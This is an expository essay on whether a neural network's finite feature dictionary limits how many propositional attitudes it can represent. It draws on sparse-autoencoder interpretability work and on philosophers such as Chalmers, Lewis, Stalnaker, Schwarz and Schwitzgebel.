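# How many distinct attitudes a neural network's internal states can represent

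## What is being counted: features, states, propositions and attitudes

An artificial neural network is a computing system in which weighted connections join layers of simple units. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Language models such as Claude and ChatGPT are networks whose basic task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Later rounds of training teach them to hold conversations and follow instructions. Interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms what happens inside such networks. Much of their work uses a list of features, which are the concepts and properties that a network seems to represent, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or sadness. The list is finite, though it may have millions of entries.

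People explain one another in terms of beliefs and desires, such as Maria's belief that the shop is open or her desire for it to be. There is no obvious limit to the things a person might believe or want. If AI systems also have beliefs and goals, or states close enough to deserve the comparison, can a network have, and keep distinct, more of them than its finite number of features? The answer depends a good deal on what one counts. Some of the vocabulary comes from machine learning and some from the philosophy of mind, and the two sets of terms do not correspond exactly.

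### Activation states, features and dictionaries

When a network processes a text, each unit takes on a number, its activation. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a transformer, the dominant design for language models, starts with a generic vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and each layer revises that vector based on the surrounding words. A layer's activation state is the list of its activations at one moment, treated as one vector. Suppose a toy layer has three units, with activations of 0.2, 0 and 1.7 while the network reads the word "Paris". Its activation state is then (0.2, 0, 1.7), and it will change at the next word. The weights stay the same unless someone trains the network further.

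A feature is a property or concept that the network represents. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space, and the further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found one such direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Nearly all the passages that activate it most strongly mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Pictures of the bridge also activate it, and other bridges and monuments do so weakly. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) recounts that when the researchers amplified activity in this direction, the model started talking obsessively about the bridge. Both findings matter because, as Millière and Buckner explain, a state represents something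 only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information in what it does next. They add that a representation, unlike a mere correlation, must be capable of error.

Nobody knows in advance which directions to look for, so researchers train a second, much simpler network to find them. This tool, a sparse autoencoder, has two layers. It takes in an activation vector x from the model under study, and its first layer turns x into a far longer list of numbers, f₁ to fₙ, setting any negative result to zero. The second layer assigns a direction d to each number and tries to rebuild the original vector as a weighted sum, where b is a constant vector:

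x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training penalises the squared distance between x and this reconstruction. It also penalises the summed lengths of the terms f₁d₁, f₂d₂ and so on, which pushes most of the f's to zero. A small number of directions must therefore account for nearly all of the reconstruction for any one token. The resulting directions form a feature dictionary, a finite list whose sparse sums approximate the layer's activations. Researchers, or another language model, label the units afterwards based on which texts activate each one.

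Chalmers's discussion of the Claude study gives round figures that can serve as a running example: a layer of roughly 10,000 dimensions, a dictionary of 34 million units, and about 100 units active at once. The 10,000 is Chalmers's stand-in, because Anthropic did not disclose the size of the model. Templeton and colleagues give the exact size of the dictionary as 33,554,432 units, but give the average number active on a token only as "fewer than 300". About 65% of the units were dead, meaning that they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves just under 12 million live units.

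A dictionary's size also differs from the number of features in the network. Researchers choose the number of units, and Templeton and colleagues trained two smaller dictionaries on the same layer, with about 1 million and 4 million units. Even the largest dictionary has gaps. Chalmers notes that it has units for only a little over half of London's boroughs, although one would expect the model to have a concept of each. The network itself might have more features than any of these dictionaries, or fewer. It can have more than 10,000 if it uses superposition, in which features share a layer's dimensions by having overlapping directions.

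### Propositions, attitudes and functional roles

A proposition, such as that Paris is in France, is what someone believes, wants or supposes, and it can be true or false. The concept of Paris alone can't be true or false. Two sentences with the same meaning express the same proposition, as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Philosophers have also wanted propositions to serve as the meanings of sentences, among other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) cites David Lewis's worry that the ordinary conception of propositions may be "something of a jumble of conflicting desiderata".

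The number of propositions there are to believe depends on what a proposition is. One common view is that a proposition is a structure built from concepts, much as a sentence is built from words. A rival view is that it is a set of possible worlds, meaning all the complete ways things might have been in which it is true. The rival view distinguishes fewer propositions. Every mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" express the same proposition, and anyone who believes one automatically believes the other. Most people find that absurd. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker replied that mathematical beliefs are really beliefs about sentences, but few philosophers have followed him. Anyone who wants to count the two equations as different things to believe needs the first view.

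An attitude is a relation to a proposition. It is identified by its type, such as belief, desire or supposition, and its content, which is the proposition. If Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life and his neighbour fears that it does, they have different attitudes with the same content. If Ahmed also hopes that it will rain, he has two attitudes of the same type. Attitudes can therefore outnumber propositions, since three types and ten propositions allow for thirty attitudes. The number is higher still if believing something with 60% confidence counts as a different attitude from believing it with 90%.

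Attitude types fall into two broad families, belief-like and desire-like, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes by their "direction of fit". A belief should match the world, and the believer is mistaken if it doesn't. Someone whose desire doesn't match the world has made no mistake and may try to change the world. Chalmers gives an example of why this difference matters when studying AI systems. A system might represent the proposition that lenders often deny loans to members of some group, which could be accurate knowledge about discrimination if the system believes it, but would be alarming if it were the system's goal.

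An attitude is occurrent when it is active at a given moment, and dispositional when it is held whether or not it is active. A sleeping person still has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France, which becomes occurrent when the person wakes up and thinks about it. On Chalmers's account, a neural network's activations encode its occurrent attitudes and its weights encode its dispositional ones. A language model could therefore have the dispositional belief about Paris at all times, but have it occurrently only for the few tokens during which it answers a question about France. The distinction between core and tacit beliefs concerns whether every dispositional belief needs its own stored representation.

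According to functionalism, an internal state is a belief that it will rain, rather than a wish for rain or no attitude at all, because of its functional role, which consists of what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses this belief as an example. Looking at the weather report causes it, and it leads a person to take an umbrella if the person also wants to stay dry. Somebody who enjoys singing in the rain can have the same belief and leave the umbrella at home, so a description of the role has to mention other mental states. The definition doesn't depend on what the state is physically made of. Neurons could play the role, and so could an activation state in a network, if the right inputs produced it and it had the right effects on later layers and on the output.

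Whether any network has beliefs and desires is still disputed. Millière and Buckner survey positions ranging from the view that all such talk is a category error to the view that ordinary conversation with a chatbot already justifies it. Chalmers tries to avoid the dispute with what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. He suggests that even a thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as being 60 degrees and aims at 70. A reader who doubts that networks have minds can take "belief" and "desire" in this weaker sense without changing the questions about how many attitudes a network can represent.

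### Propositional interpretability and thought logging

Chalmers calls the project of explaining an AI system through its attitudes "propositional interpretability." He contrasts it with conceptual interpretability, which identifies only the concepts a system is using. For example, if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in a model, a list of active concepts does not show whether the model is representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

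Chalmers challenges the field to develop thought logging. A thought logger would take as input the computational facts about a network, such as its weights, activations and history, and any relevant facts about its surroundings. It would output a running list of the network's attitudes. Chalmers's short example, from a game of chess, lists the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and finally the move. Each entry gives a type and a content, and the judgment also has a degree. David Lewis proposed much the same format in 1974, with a time added, for describing a human subject.

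Chalmers thinks a feature dictionary would go part of the way towards such a log. One could run the sparse autoencoder alongside Claude as it answers questions and record which units are active at each token, producing a feature log. Unlike methods that test for one proposition at a time, this doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand what to look for. But the entries are of different kinds. The unit for Rwanda plausibly corresponds to a concept. The unit for sycophancy is active when the model is being sycophantic, which doesn't require a concept of sycophancy, so this unit may track something more like a character trait. A unit that responds to unsafe code could correspond to a whole proposition, that this code is unsafe. Chalmers allows that some units might even correspond to an attitude, such as the model's uncertainty.

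Chalmers thinks sparse autoencoders suit concepts better than propositions. A few propositions may have units of their own, but he calls it "out of the question" that all of them do. He finds it more plausible that the network somehow combines its representations of *Australia* and *hot* into a representation of the proposition that Australia is hot, and interpretability researchers need to find out how. This is the binding problem. Chalmers points to early experimental work on it but warns that there is a long way to go. The type of attitude raises a similar difficulty, because published work had not clearly shown that sparse autoencoders capture goals or probabilities.

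Chalmers also doubts that a thought log could be complete, because a given AI system probably has infinitely many attitudes. Anyone who believes a proposition p arguably also believes, dispositionally, that p or q, for every q. Someone who believes that Paris is in France would then also believe that Paris is in France or snails can fly. Chalmers suggests that the logger could record only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or that it could answer queries about attitudes that meet some criterion.

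Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a network will reveal its attitudes. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. A scientist may accept a theory without thinking it literally true. Both states guide behavior and show some coherence, so a classifier trained to find "what the model takes to be true" in the activations could respond equally well to either. Friedman and Duede argue that telling them apart requires watching how the system behaves as the evidence and the practical stakes change, since acceptance varies with the stakes and belief should not. This is a good argument against inferring attitude types directly from a probe. But it concerns how to find out which attitudes a network has, and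 a network might have many that no current method can identify.

### How many at once, and how many in all

The number of attitudes a network can have can mean either the number it has at one time or the number of different attitudes it could have across all the inputs it might ever receive. These two counts can differ without contradicting each other. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display shows one number at a time, but it can show a hundred million different whole numbers, from 0 to 99,999,999.

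The same contrast applies to human beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on belief observes that only a few of a person's beliefs can be at the front of the mind at any moment, but that a person can potentially believe an indefinitely large number of things, including that elephants despise bowling and that 245 + 382 = 627. In the running example, the 100 or so active units bear on what the network could be representing at one moment, while the 34 million units in the dictionary bear on the range of things it could represent at different times. We can't infer from the 100 active units that the model is capable of only 100 thoughts, or from the endless variety of thoughts it might have that it is having endlessly many now.

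The distinction between occurrent and dispositional attitudes is separate from this one. In Chalmers's example, a believer in p has infinitely many beliefs of the form "p or q" at the same time, but these are dispositional, and hardly any will ever become occurrent. So the number of attitudes at one time may be small if one counts only occurrent attitudes and infinite if one includes dispositional ones. The question about range is clearest for occurrent attitudes in a network with fixed weights, because further training could change the dispositional beliefs themselves, and the question would then be about a different set of beliefs.

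### The finite-dictionary argument

The following argument concludes that features do limit the range of attitudes a network's internal states can represent. It is a reconstruction, meant to be tested, and belongs to no particular author. It concerns how many propositions a network can keep apart. A network keeps two propositions apart if believing one is a different state, for that network, from believing the other.

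1. Distinct attitudes need distinct internal states, each with a functional role of its own.
2. The only internal states that can play such roles are single features.
3. A network has a finite number of features, n.
4. There are more than n propositions that one might believe, want or suppose.

Therefore a network with n features cannot keep more than n propositions apart, and some propositions are bound to be left over.

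The conclusion follows from the premises by counting. If every belief needs its own feature, a network can't have more beliefs than features, just as a hotel with 200 single rooms can't fit 201 guests. Desires and suppositions would leave fewer features for beliefs, since by the first two premises a belief that it will rain and a desire that it rain would each need a separate feature.

If each unit of the dictionary in the running example counts as one feature, the argument puts the limit at 33,554,432. The fourth premise can hold without infinitely many propositions, because a finite set is enough to exceed that limit. A gazetteer of 6,000 towns yields 35,994,000 propositions of the form "A lies north of B", one for each ordered pair of different towns. If the premises are true, at least 2.4 million of those propositions have no state of their own in that layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, even if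 the layer represents nothing else.

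## How functional role tells one attitude from another

The finite-dictionary argument rests on the premise that distinct attitudes need distinct internal states, each with its own functional role. "Internal state" can mean a part of a network, such as one active feature, or the condition of the whole network at a moment. Functionalists disagree about which of these must differ when two attitudes differ. Some distinguish attitudes only by what the system would do in various circumstances.

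In the 1960s Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, compared the mind to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a table of instructions such as "in state 1, given input A, go to state 2 and produce output B". He treated each mental state as one of the states in the table. But each table state is a state of the whole system, so the machine can be in only one at a time, whereas a person can be in pain, believe that it is Tuesday and want lunch all at once. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most functionalists now use a method that David Lewis developed.

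### Defining two states at once

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduced the method with a murder mystery. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they learn from the story that X is whoever did what the detective says X did, and likewise for Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other trio, then X is Plum.

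Lewis treated common-sense psychology as a story of this kind. Its plot consists of the platitudes that everybody knows about how mental states arise from perception, lead to behavior and affect one another. A very small psychology might have three platitudes and two mental states:

1. Seeing rain through the window causes the belief that it is raining.
2. Shivering in wet clothes causes the desire to stay dry.
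3. The belief and the desire together cause a person to pick up an umbrella, and neither does so alone.

The first step is to join these into one long sentence. The second is to replace the two mental terms with the variables x and y, keeping the ordinary words for rain, clothes and umbrellas. The third is to put "there are" at the front:

There are states x and y such that seeing rain causes x, shivering in wet clothes causes y, and x and y together, but neither alone, cause a person to pick up an umbrella.

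This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, which takes its name from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It has no mental vocabulary left in it. Lewis added the requirement that only one pair of states fits. If T(x, y) abbreviates everything after "such that", B stands for the belief and D for the desire, the definition is:

(B, D) = the one pair (x, y) for which T(x, y) is true

The belief's role can mention the desire, and the desire's role the belief, without circularity because the definition picks out both states together, using only words that people already understood. If researchers found that two activation patterns in some network were the only pair to fit the definition, they could conclude that the first pattern was that network's belief that it is raining. A different network might use different patterns.

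The first two platitudes matter because the third alone doesn't distinguish the belief from the desire, since it stays true when x and y are swapped. Lewis held in 1972 that when two sets of things fit a theory equally well, its new terms name nothing. But he allowed a few platitudes to be false, as long as one set of states comes close enough to fitting the rest, and closer than any other.

The premise of the finite-dictionary argument looks right in this two-state psychology, which has a separate state for each of its two attitudes. But a full psychology would need a separate name for every belief, and there are at least as many possible beliefs as propositions. Lewis considered this objection in a footnote and answered that belief is really one state, which relates people to propositions much as centigrade temperature relates objects to numbers. The platitudes would then contain variables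 for propositions. One might be that for any p and q, a person who believes p, and also believes that if p then q, tends to believe q.

A single platitude of this sort covers endlessly many beliefs. It gives each belief a role, but it doesn't follow that each has its own occupant inside the believer, as X, Y and Z did. The platitude leaves open what must differ inside someone who believes p rather than q, and functionalists have answered that question in several ways.

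### One symbol for each content

The language-of-thought hypothesis, which Jerry Fodor did most to develop, is the answer that best fits the premise. Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, summarizes it as the claim that each type of attitude has its own computational relation and each content has a mental representation that means it. Jones believes that snow is white if a symbol in Jones's head means that snow is white and Jones's mind processes it in the way reserved for beliefs. Philosophers often describe this as having a sentence in the "belief box". The same sentence in the "desire box" would be a desire that snow be white, because Jones's mind would process it in the way reserved for desires.

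In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss AI agents that researchers placed in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent consists of a language model and a memory file in plain English. They suggest that the best candidate for an agent's belief that P is a sentence in the file that states P, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence beginning "You desire that". One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party and went round inviting every resident. Counting the lines of text in the file would be a fair start on counting such an agent's attitudes. However, the file is outside the language model, so its lines are no evidence that the model's own activations have a similar format.

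On the language-of-thought view, distinct attitudes need distinct parts, namely sentences, but those sentences can share words. Representing the gazetteer's 35,994,000 propositions of the form "A lies north of B" would take only 6,001 symbols, one for each town and one for "lies north of". So someone who accepts this view can agree that distinct attitudes need distinct states and still reject the finite-dictionary argument, because the argument's second premise allows only single features to play the functional roles.

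The harder problem for the view is explaining when two symbols count as the same. Aydede considers typing them by their physical properties, by their meaning and by their functional role. It is very unlikely that everyone who believes that snow is white has a physically identical symbol. If a symbol's meaning is only what it refers to, then Oedipus had one belief where he seems to have had two, since Jocasta was his mother. He was happy to marry Jocasta but wanted not to marry his mother. Functional role can separate the two, since his thoughts of "Jocasta" and "Mother" led him to act differently. But it also separates too many symbols, because any two people draw somewhat different conclusions from the thought that a dog is nearby, and so by a strict standard no two people ever share a belief. Aydede argues that accounts based on a symbol's role inside one head cannot solve this problem.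 The problem matters less when counting attitudes within a single network with fixed weights, but it would return if someone asked whether further training had changed an old belief or replaced it.

In *Must Beliefs Be Sentences?*, Loar (1982) defends a functional theory of attitudes that is consistent with a language of thought, made up of inner sentences, but doesn't imply one, so that the existence of beliefs wouldn't depend on an unproven hypothesis about the brain. His theory needs conceptual roles that one can ascribe to different people, and he concedes that without them the language of thought has the advantage. In *A Reply to Brian Loar's "Must Beliefs Be Sentences?"*, Fodor (1982) argues that Loar overstates the contrast between functionalism and the language of thought, and that the only functionalism likely to be adequate treats attitudes as relations to mental representations.

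The dispute has continued, with more attention to hardware. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that evidence from neuroscience rules out Fodor's version of the language of thought hypothesis, in which the brain processes digital symbols much as a conventional computer does. He thinks the evidence supports a weaker version for some human thought. He counts a system of representations as language-like if it has constituents that act as subjects and predicates, these combine into something like simple sentences, and simple sentences combine into complex ones. His argument is about brains, but a network's activation vectors could also meet these conditions if they combined in the same ways.

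### One map, many beliefs

Lewis (1994) did not think that common-sense psychology requires inner sentences. In *Reduction of Mind*, he imagines a piece of paper that represents one Melbourne suburb, Collingwood, as east of another, Fitzroy. If the paper has writing on it, one may be able to tear off a snippet with exactly that content. If it is a map, any snippet that shows this will also show more, such as whether the two suburbs are adjacent. Lewis suspected that minds might be like maps. In that case "beliefs" would be what he called a "bogus plural", like "the blues" or "the shivers", and content would belong to a person's entire system of beliefs and desires.

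Lewis allowed us to say that somebody has the belief that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, as long as we mean only that the person has some mental map or other on which Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. Countless different maps meet that condition, and he insisted that being in one of many possible states cannot itself occupy a causal role. The person turns left because of the particular map they have, not because they have some map that meets the condition.

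Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, agrees with Lewis about the map but defends the plural "beliefs". He replies that the word refers to the propositions a person believes, not to whatever in the head represents them. A person can believe a great many propositions by having a single map. This seems right, and it means that Lewis's observation about snippets shows that one can't count beliefs by counting pieces of the representation, but is no evidence that there are few beliefs.

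Stalnaker also distinguishes two kinds of holism that are easy to confuse. The first is that a representation, such as a map, can't be divided into pieces that each represent one proposition. Even so, redrawing a map with Collingwood and Fitzroy swapped leaves most of what it represents unchanged. The second is that a small change might alter the meaning of everything, as could happen in other systems. This would be a much bigger problem for counting attitudes, because a network that learned one new fact would have nearly all its old beliefs replaced by new ones.

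### Eight worlds and 256 propositions

In *Inquiry*, Stalnaker (1984) defends the view that propositions are sets of possible worlds. This view makes it easy to calculate how many beliefs a single state can amount to.

Suppose that only three things can vary: whether it is raining, whether the shop is open and whether the bus is running. If they vary independently, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. A proposition is any set of these worlds. Each world is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2⁸ = 256 propositions. The proposition that it is raining is the set of the four rainy worlds. The 256 include a trivial proposition, true in all eight worlds, and a contradictory one, true in none.

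A believer's whole state rules out some worlds and leaves others open, and the believer believes every proposition that is true in all the open ones. If Maria has ruled out every world except the one in which it is raining, the shop is open and the bus is running, she believes every proposition whose set of worlds includes that one. Each of the other seven worlds can be in the set or out of it, so there are 2⁷ = 128 such propositions, and her one state is a belief in all of them. They include that it is raining, that it is raining and the shop is open, and that it is raining or the bus is not running. If she doesn't know whether the bus is running, two worlds are open and she believes 2⁶ = 64 propositions.

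| Worlds left open | Number of such whole states | Propositions believed in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 128 |
| 2 | 28 | 64 |
| 3 | 56 | 32 |
| 4 | 70 | 16 |
| 5 | 56 | 8 |
| 6 | 28 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

There are 255 whole states. In each of the 15 that leave only rainy worlds open, Maria believes that it is raining, so that belief is not identical to any one whole state. Similarly, a traveller could have any of many different maps that place Collingwood to the east.

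Eight on-off units, one for each world, could record which of the 255 states a network is in. None of the units would stand for the belief that it is raining. Yet the network would distinguish all 255 propositions that can be believed, since for any two of them there is a state in which it believes one and not the other. If each unit counts as a feature, then eight features distinguish far more than eight propositions, which is a counterexample to the conclusion of the finite-dictionary argument.

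The example is simplified. Thirty yes-or-no facts make more than a billion worlds, so no network could have a unit for each in any realistic case. Maria also can't believe that it is raining and that the shop is open without believing that both are true, whereas real people often miss the consequences of their beliefs. Part of the original premise still holds, because the network needs 255 different whole states to have all these different sets of beliefs. Seven on-off units would be too few, since they have only 128 settings.

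### Dispositions without parts

Dispositionalists think that having an attitude consists in being inclined to act and react in certain ways, not in having a particular internal state, even when that state is considered as a whole. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone with this belief is inclined to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them, think less of a friend's taste for wearing them, and so on indefinitely. An alien with a very different brain would share the belief if it shared these inclinations. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain causes the outgoing behavior, but being an extravert consists in the pattern of behavior and feeling. He therefore regards the attempt to count stored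 beliefs as a pseudopuzzle.

Schwitzgebel's own account includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, which makes it hard to apply to AI systems. For them he defines belief\*, which leaves out experience. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently gives that answer when asked and often uses it to answer other questions where it is relevant.

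Interpretationism is a closely related view. Its best-known defenders, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires would make good rational sense of its behavior. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that neither view requires any particular internal structure. As an extreme case, Schwitzgebel says that on views that consider only behavior, a block of undifferentiated balsa wood would believe that the dungarees were hideous if it always acted and reacted exactly as such a believer does. He adds that such a block is presumably physically impossible, but if these views are right about what belief is, belief doesn't require separate internal parts.

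A spring scale is an everyday example of one thing with many dispositions. It would show 60 kilograms if a person of that weight stood on it, and 61 if a slightly heavier person did. It has hundreds of these dispositions, and they all depend on the same spring. Similarly, one set of weights could give a network dispositions to answer millions of questions without a separate part for each answer. On these views, two propositions are distinct objects of belief for a network if believing one would involve different dispositions from believing the other.

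Lewis accepted much of this but held that beliefs and desires belong to an inner state that typically causes the behavior. He wanted to allow for an incurable paralytic with a rich mental life and for a resolute actor who never shows his real opinions. He thought we should interpret the state by asking which beliefs and desires would best make sense of the behavior it typically causes. The inner state must be real, but it can be a single state of the whole system.

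### Propositions as points on a scale

Lewis's remark about temperature suggests a more general way to think about contents, often called the measurement view. A temperature of 12 degrees is a real condition of an object, but the number 12 isn't inside the object. People use numbers to keep track of temperatures because numbers have a convenient structure. On this view, people use propositions to keep track of states of mind for the same reason.

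Schwarz (2015), in *Functionalism and the nature of propositions*, works this out with a simplified theory of choice. Let P be a function that gives each proposition a probability, and V a function that measures how good it would be if the proposition were true. An agent has the degrees of belief P and the values V if it is in a state that tends to cause the choices with the highest expected value given P and V. Schwarz admits that the theory is too simple, but thinks the complications would not affect his point.

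In this theory, propositions must meet three conditions. They must combine under "and", "or" and "not" roughly as logic requires. There must be enough of them, and of enough different kinds, to describe an agent who is unsure about almost anything. The theory must also specify which propositions each possible choice would make true. For example, turning left makes it true that the agent turns left. Otherwise, we couldn't use statements about an agent's beliefs to predict what it does.

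Sets of worlds might meet these demands, although Schwarz has some doubts about whether there are enough of them. If they do, so do functions that assign "true" to some worlds and "false" to the rest, and so do infinitely many other things. The philosopher Jeff King regards this as an embarrassment and asks which of them the propositions really are. Schwarz thinks the question is confused, like asking whether an object's temperature is really 12, its value in Celsius, or about 54, its value in Fahrenheit.

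In Schwarz's theory, the counterpart of an object's temperature is the whole pair of P and V, and individual beliefs are details of that pair. The analogy can therefore hold even though an object has one temperature at a time and a believer has many beliefs. The example of the eight worlds shows how much detail a few quantities can carry. Each world has a probability, and the eight probabilities add up to 1, so seven of them can vary freely and together determine the eighth. The probability of a proposition is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true, so these seven numbers fix the agent's confidence in all 256 propositions.

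The measurement view therefore requires distinct states of the whole network, as Stalnaker's does, but not a separate part for each attitude. It also gives a reason to be cautious about large counts, because two propositions might label the same state. Describing a network with a richer stock of propositions doesn't give it new states, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't give an object new temperatures.

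### Whether role separates equivalent propositions

That possibility is open for propositions true in exactly the same worlds. Philosophers call contents coarse if such propositions count as one, and fine if they can count as several. Stalnaker argues that functional role makes contents coarse. Stanley's *"Assertion" and Intentionality* (2010) sets out the argument, which begins from two claims about what belief is.

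The first claim, about what beliefs do, is that a person believes p if they tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if p and their other beliefs were true. If p and q are true in the same worlds, replacing p with q in this definition changes nothing. The second claim, about where beliefs come from, is that under ideal conditions a person believes p only if p is true, and believes it because of p or something that entails p. Tree rings indicate a tree's age in much the same way. Stalnaker holds that a state that indicates p also indicates every proposition equivalent to p.

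If contents are coarse, anyone with any beliefs at all believes every mathematical truth, even a pupil who writes that 245 + 382 = 617. Stalnaker recognizes that this looks bad. Given an argument for coarse contents and apparent counterexamples to them, he wrote in *Inquiry*, "the proper response is not so clear". He looked for other explanations of the counterexamples.

Stanley doubts that Stalnaker's account of belief leads to coarse contents, because the argument from indication seems to presuppose that facts themselves are coarse. Someone who thinks that 17 being prime and a triangle's angles summing to 180 degrees are different facts has no reason to grant that a state indicating the first must indicate the second.

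The argument from action has a gap as well. It works for Stalnaker's definition of belief, but functionalists need not adopt that definition. That definition itself uses the words "beliefs" and "desires", so it needs something like Lewis's method to avoid circularity. Common-sense psychology includes platitudes about reasoning and speech as well as action. Suppose a pupil has learned that 17 is prime but has never studied geometry. She won't try to arrange 17 chairs in several equal rows of more than one chair, and she will shrug if asked about the angles of a triangle. Her belief about 17 has causes and effects that a belief about triangles would not have. It is difficult to find a functional definition of belief that is plausible, avoids circularity and still makes the argument for coarse contents valid. Functionalists can therefore hold that contents are fine, though this doesn't prove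 that they are.

Anyone who distinguishes believing p from believing an equivalent q must explain what makes a believer's state one belief rather than the other, a question Stalnaker presses in *Mental Content and Linguistic Form* (1990). One answer is that the state has the same structure as the sentence that reports it. Stalnaker objects with the case of Angus, who believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. Angus says so and plans his journeys accordingly. If he turned out to store the information as a mental map, nobody would conclude that he had never believed it. Another answer is that the believer would assent to one sentence and not the other. Stalnaker finds this more promising but notes that it rules out believers who don't speak, such as intelligent Martians who live and die alone. This objection is weaker for language models, because they produce sentences.

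Schwarz notes that his theory could count "A and (B or C)" and "(A and B) or (A and C)" as different propositions, as long as they always have the same probability. But then the difference between them would never affect a choice. It would have to show up in something his simple theory omits, such as how long the agent takes to see that one follows from the other, or what it says when asked. So contents are coarse if functional role covers only which outcomes an agent steers towards, but they can be much finer if it also covers inference and speech.

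For the finite-dictionary argument, whether contents are coarse or fine determines whether a network might have one mathematical belief or infinitely many. It doesn't change the number of propositions in the gazetteer. The towns could have been elsewhere, so for any two of the 35,994,000 propositions there is a possible world in which one is true and the other false, and they count as distinct even if contents are coarse. There are therefore still more propositions to believe than units in the dictionary.

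## How a finite store can support unlimited beliefs

The gazetteer contains a large but finite number of propositions, while some ordinary beliefs seem to bring infinitely many others with them. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, gives the example of Cynthia, who believes that there are a few bottles of beer in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, and so on. She would agree with any of these if asked, would be surprised to find one false, and acts as if they are all true. But no brain has room to store a separate sentence about each number.

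### Core and tacit beliefs

The puzzle is hardest for representationalists, who hold that believing something normally requires an internal representation with that content. The language-of-thought hypothesis is one version of this view. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, Hartry Field, William Lycan and other philosophers responded by distinguishing core beliefs, which a person explicitly stores, from tacit beliefs, which follow quickly from the stored ones.

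Suppose Cynthia stores the sentence "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door". To conclude that there are fewer than 101, she only has to compare 4 with 101, and she can do the same with any other number. One stored sentence and one procedure therefore give her infinitely many beliefs. She also knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer and that whatever is in the door is in the fridge, so she tacitly believes that there are four bottles of cheap beer in the fridge, that there are fewer than five, and so on.

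The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that calling tacit beliefs "dispositional", as some philosophers do, can cause confusion, because a core belief is also dispositional in the usual sense whenever its owner isn't thinking about it. The encyclopedia also notes that the puzzle might not arise if minds store maps. A map of the solar system that shows eight planets also represents that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

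Daniel Dennett suggested that being able to derive something quickly might be enough for believing it tacitly, but he doubted that beliefs are stored items at all. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) quotes him telling an audience that they surely already knew that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, though the thought had probably never occurred to them. *A Defense of Intentional Realism* (Klempner, 1997) explains Dennett's view through his comparison of beliefs with centers of gravity. An engineer can predict how a chair will tip by treating all its weight as acting at one point. The chair really does have a center of gravity, but nobody could cut the chair open and take it out. On Dennett's view, people really do have beliefs in the same way, because they are disposed to behave as would be rational if they had them.

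This comparison suggests that unlimited beliefs need not require unlimited storage. A chair's center of gravity might be less than 1 meter from the floor, less than 1.1 meters, less than 1.2 meters, and so on, but it would be a mistake to ask where the chair stores these facts. If Dennett is right, asking where Cynthia stores her belief about the 101 bottles is a similar mistake.

### Schwitzgebel's objections and the replies

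Schwitzgebel thinks the distinction between core and tacit beliefs causes representationalists more trouble than it saves them. Even leaving large numbers aside, he estimates that Cynthia has a billion beliefs about the beer. He imagines nine variables, such as location, price, brand and type of container, each with ten independent values, which makes 10⁹ combinations. She might believe, for example, that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, or that there are about four bottled beers in the usual place. Storing even 1% of these beliefs would take 10 million representations for one minor set of facts, so nearly all of them must be tacit. Representationalists usually say that in the normal case a believer has a stored representation with exactly the content of the belief, but by this count such cases are very rare.

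A representationalist can accept the arithmetic. Suppose the ten values of each variable are ten descriptions that all fit the beer, such as "in the door", "in the fridge" and "in the kitchen". Cynthia could then store ninety short facts, one for each value, and get all billion combinations by joining facts with "and". But the representationalist must give up the idea that everyday talk about beliefs matches what people have stored, since we would credit Cynthia with any of the billion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that any respectable version of their theory "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription", and they would rather rely on cognitive science than on those intuitions.

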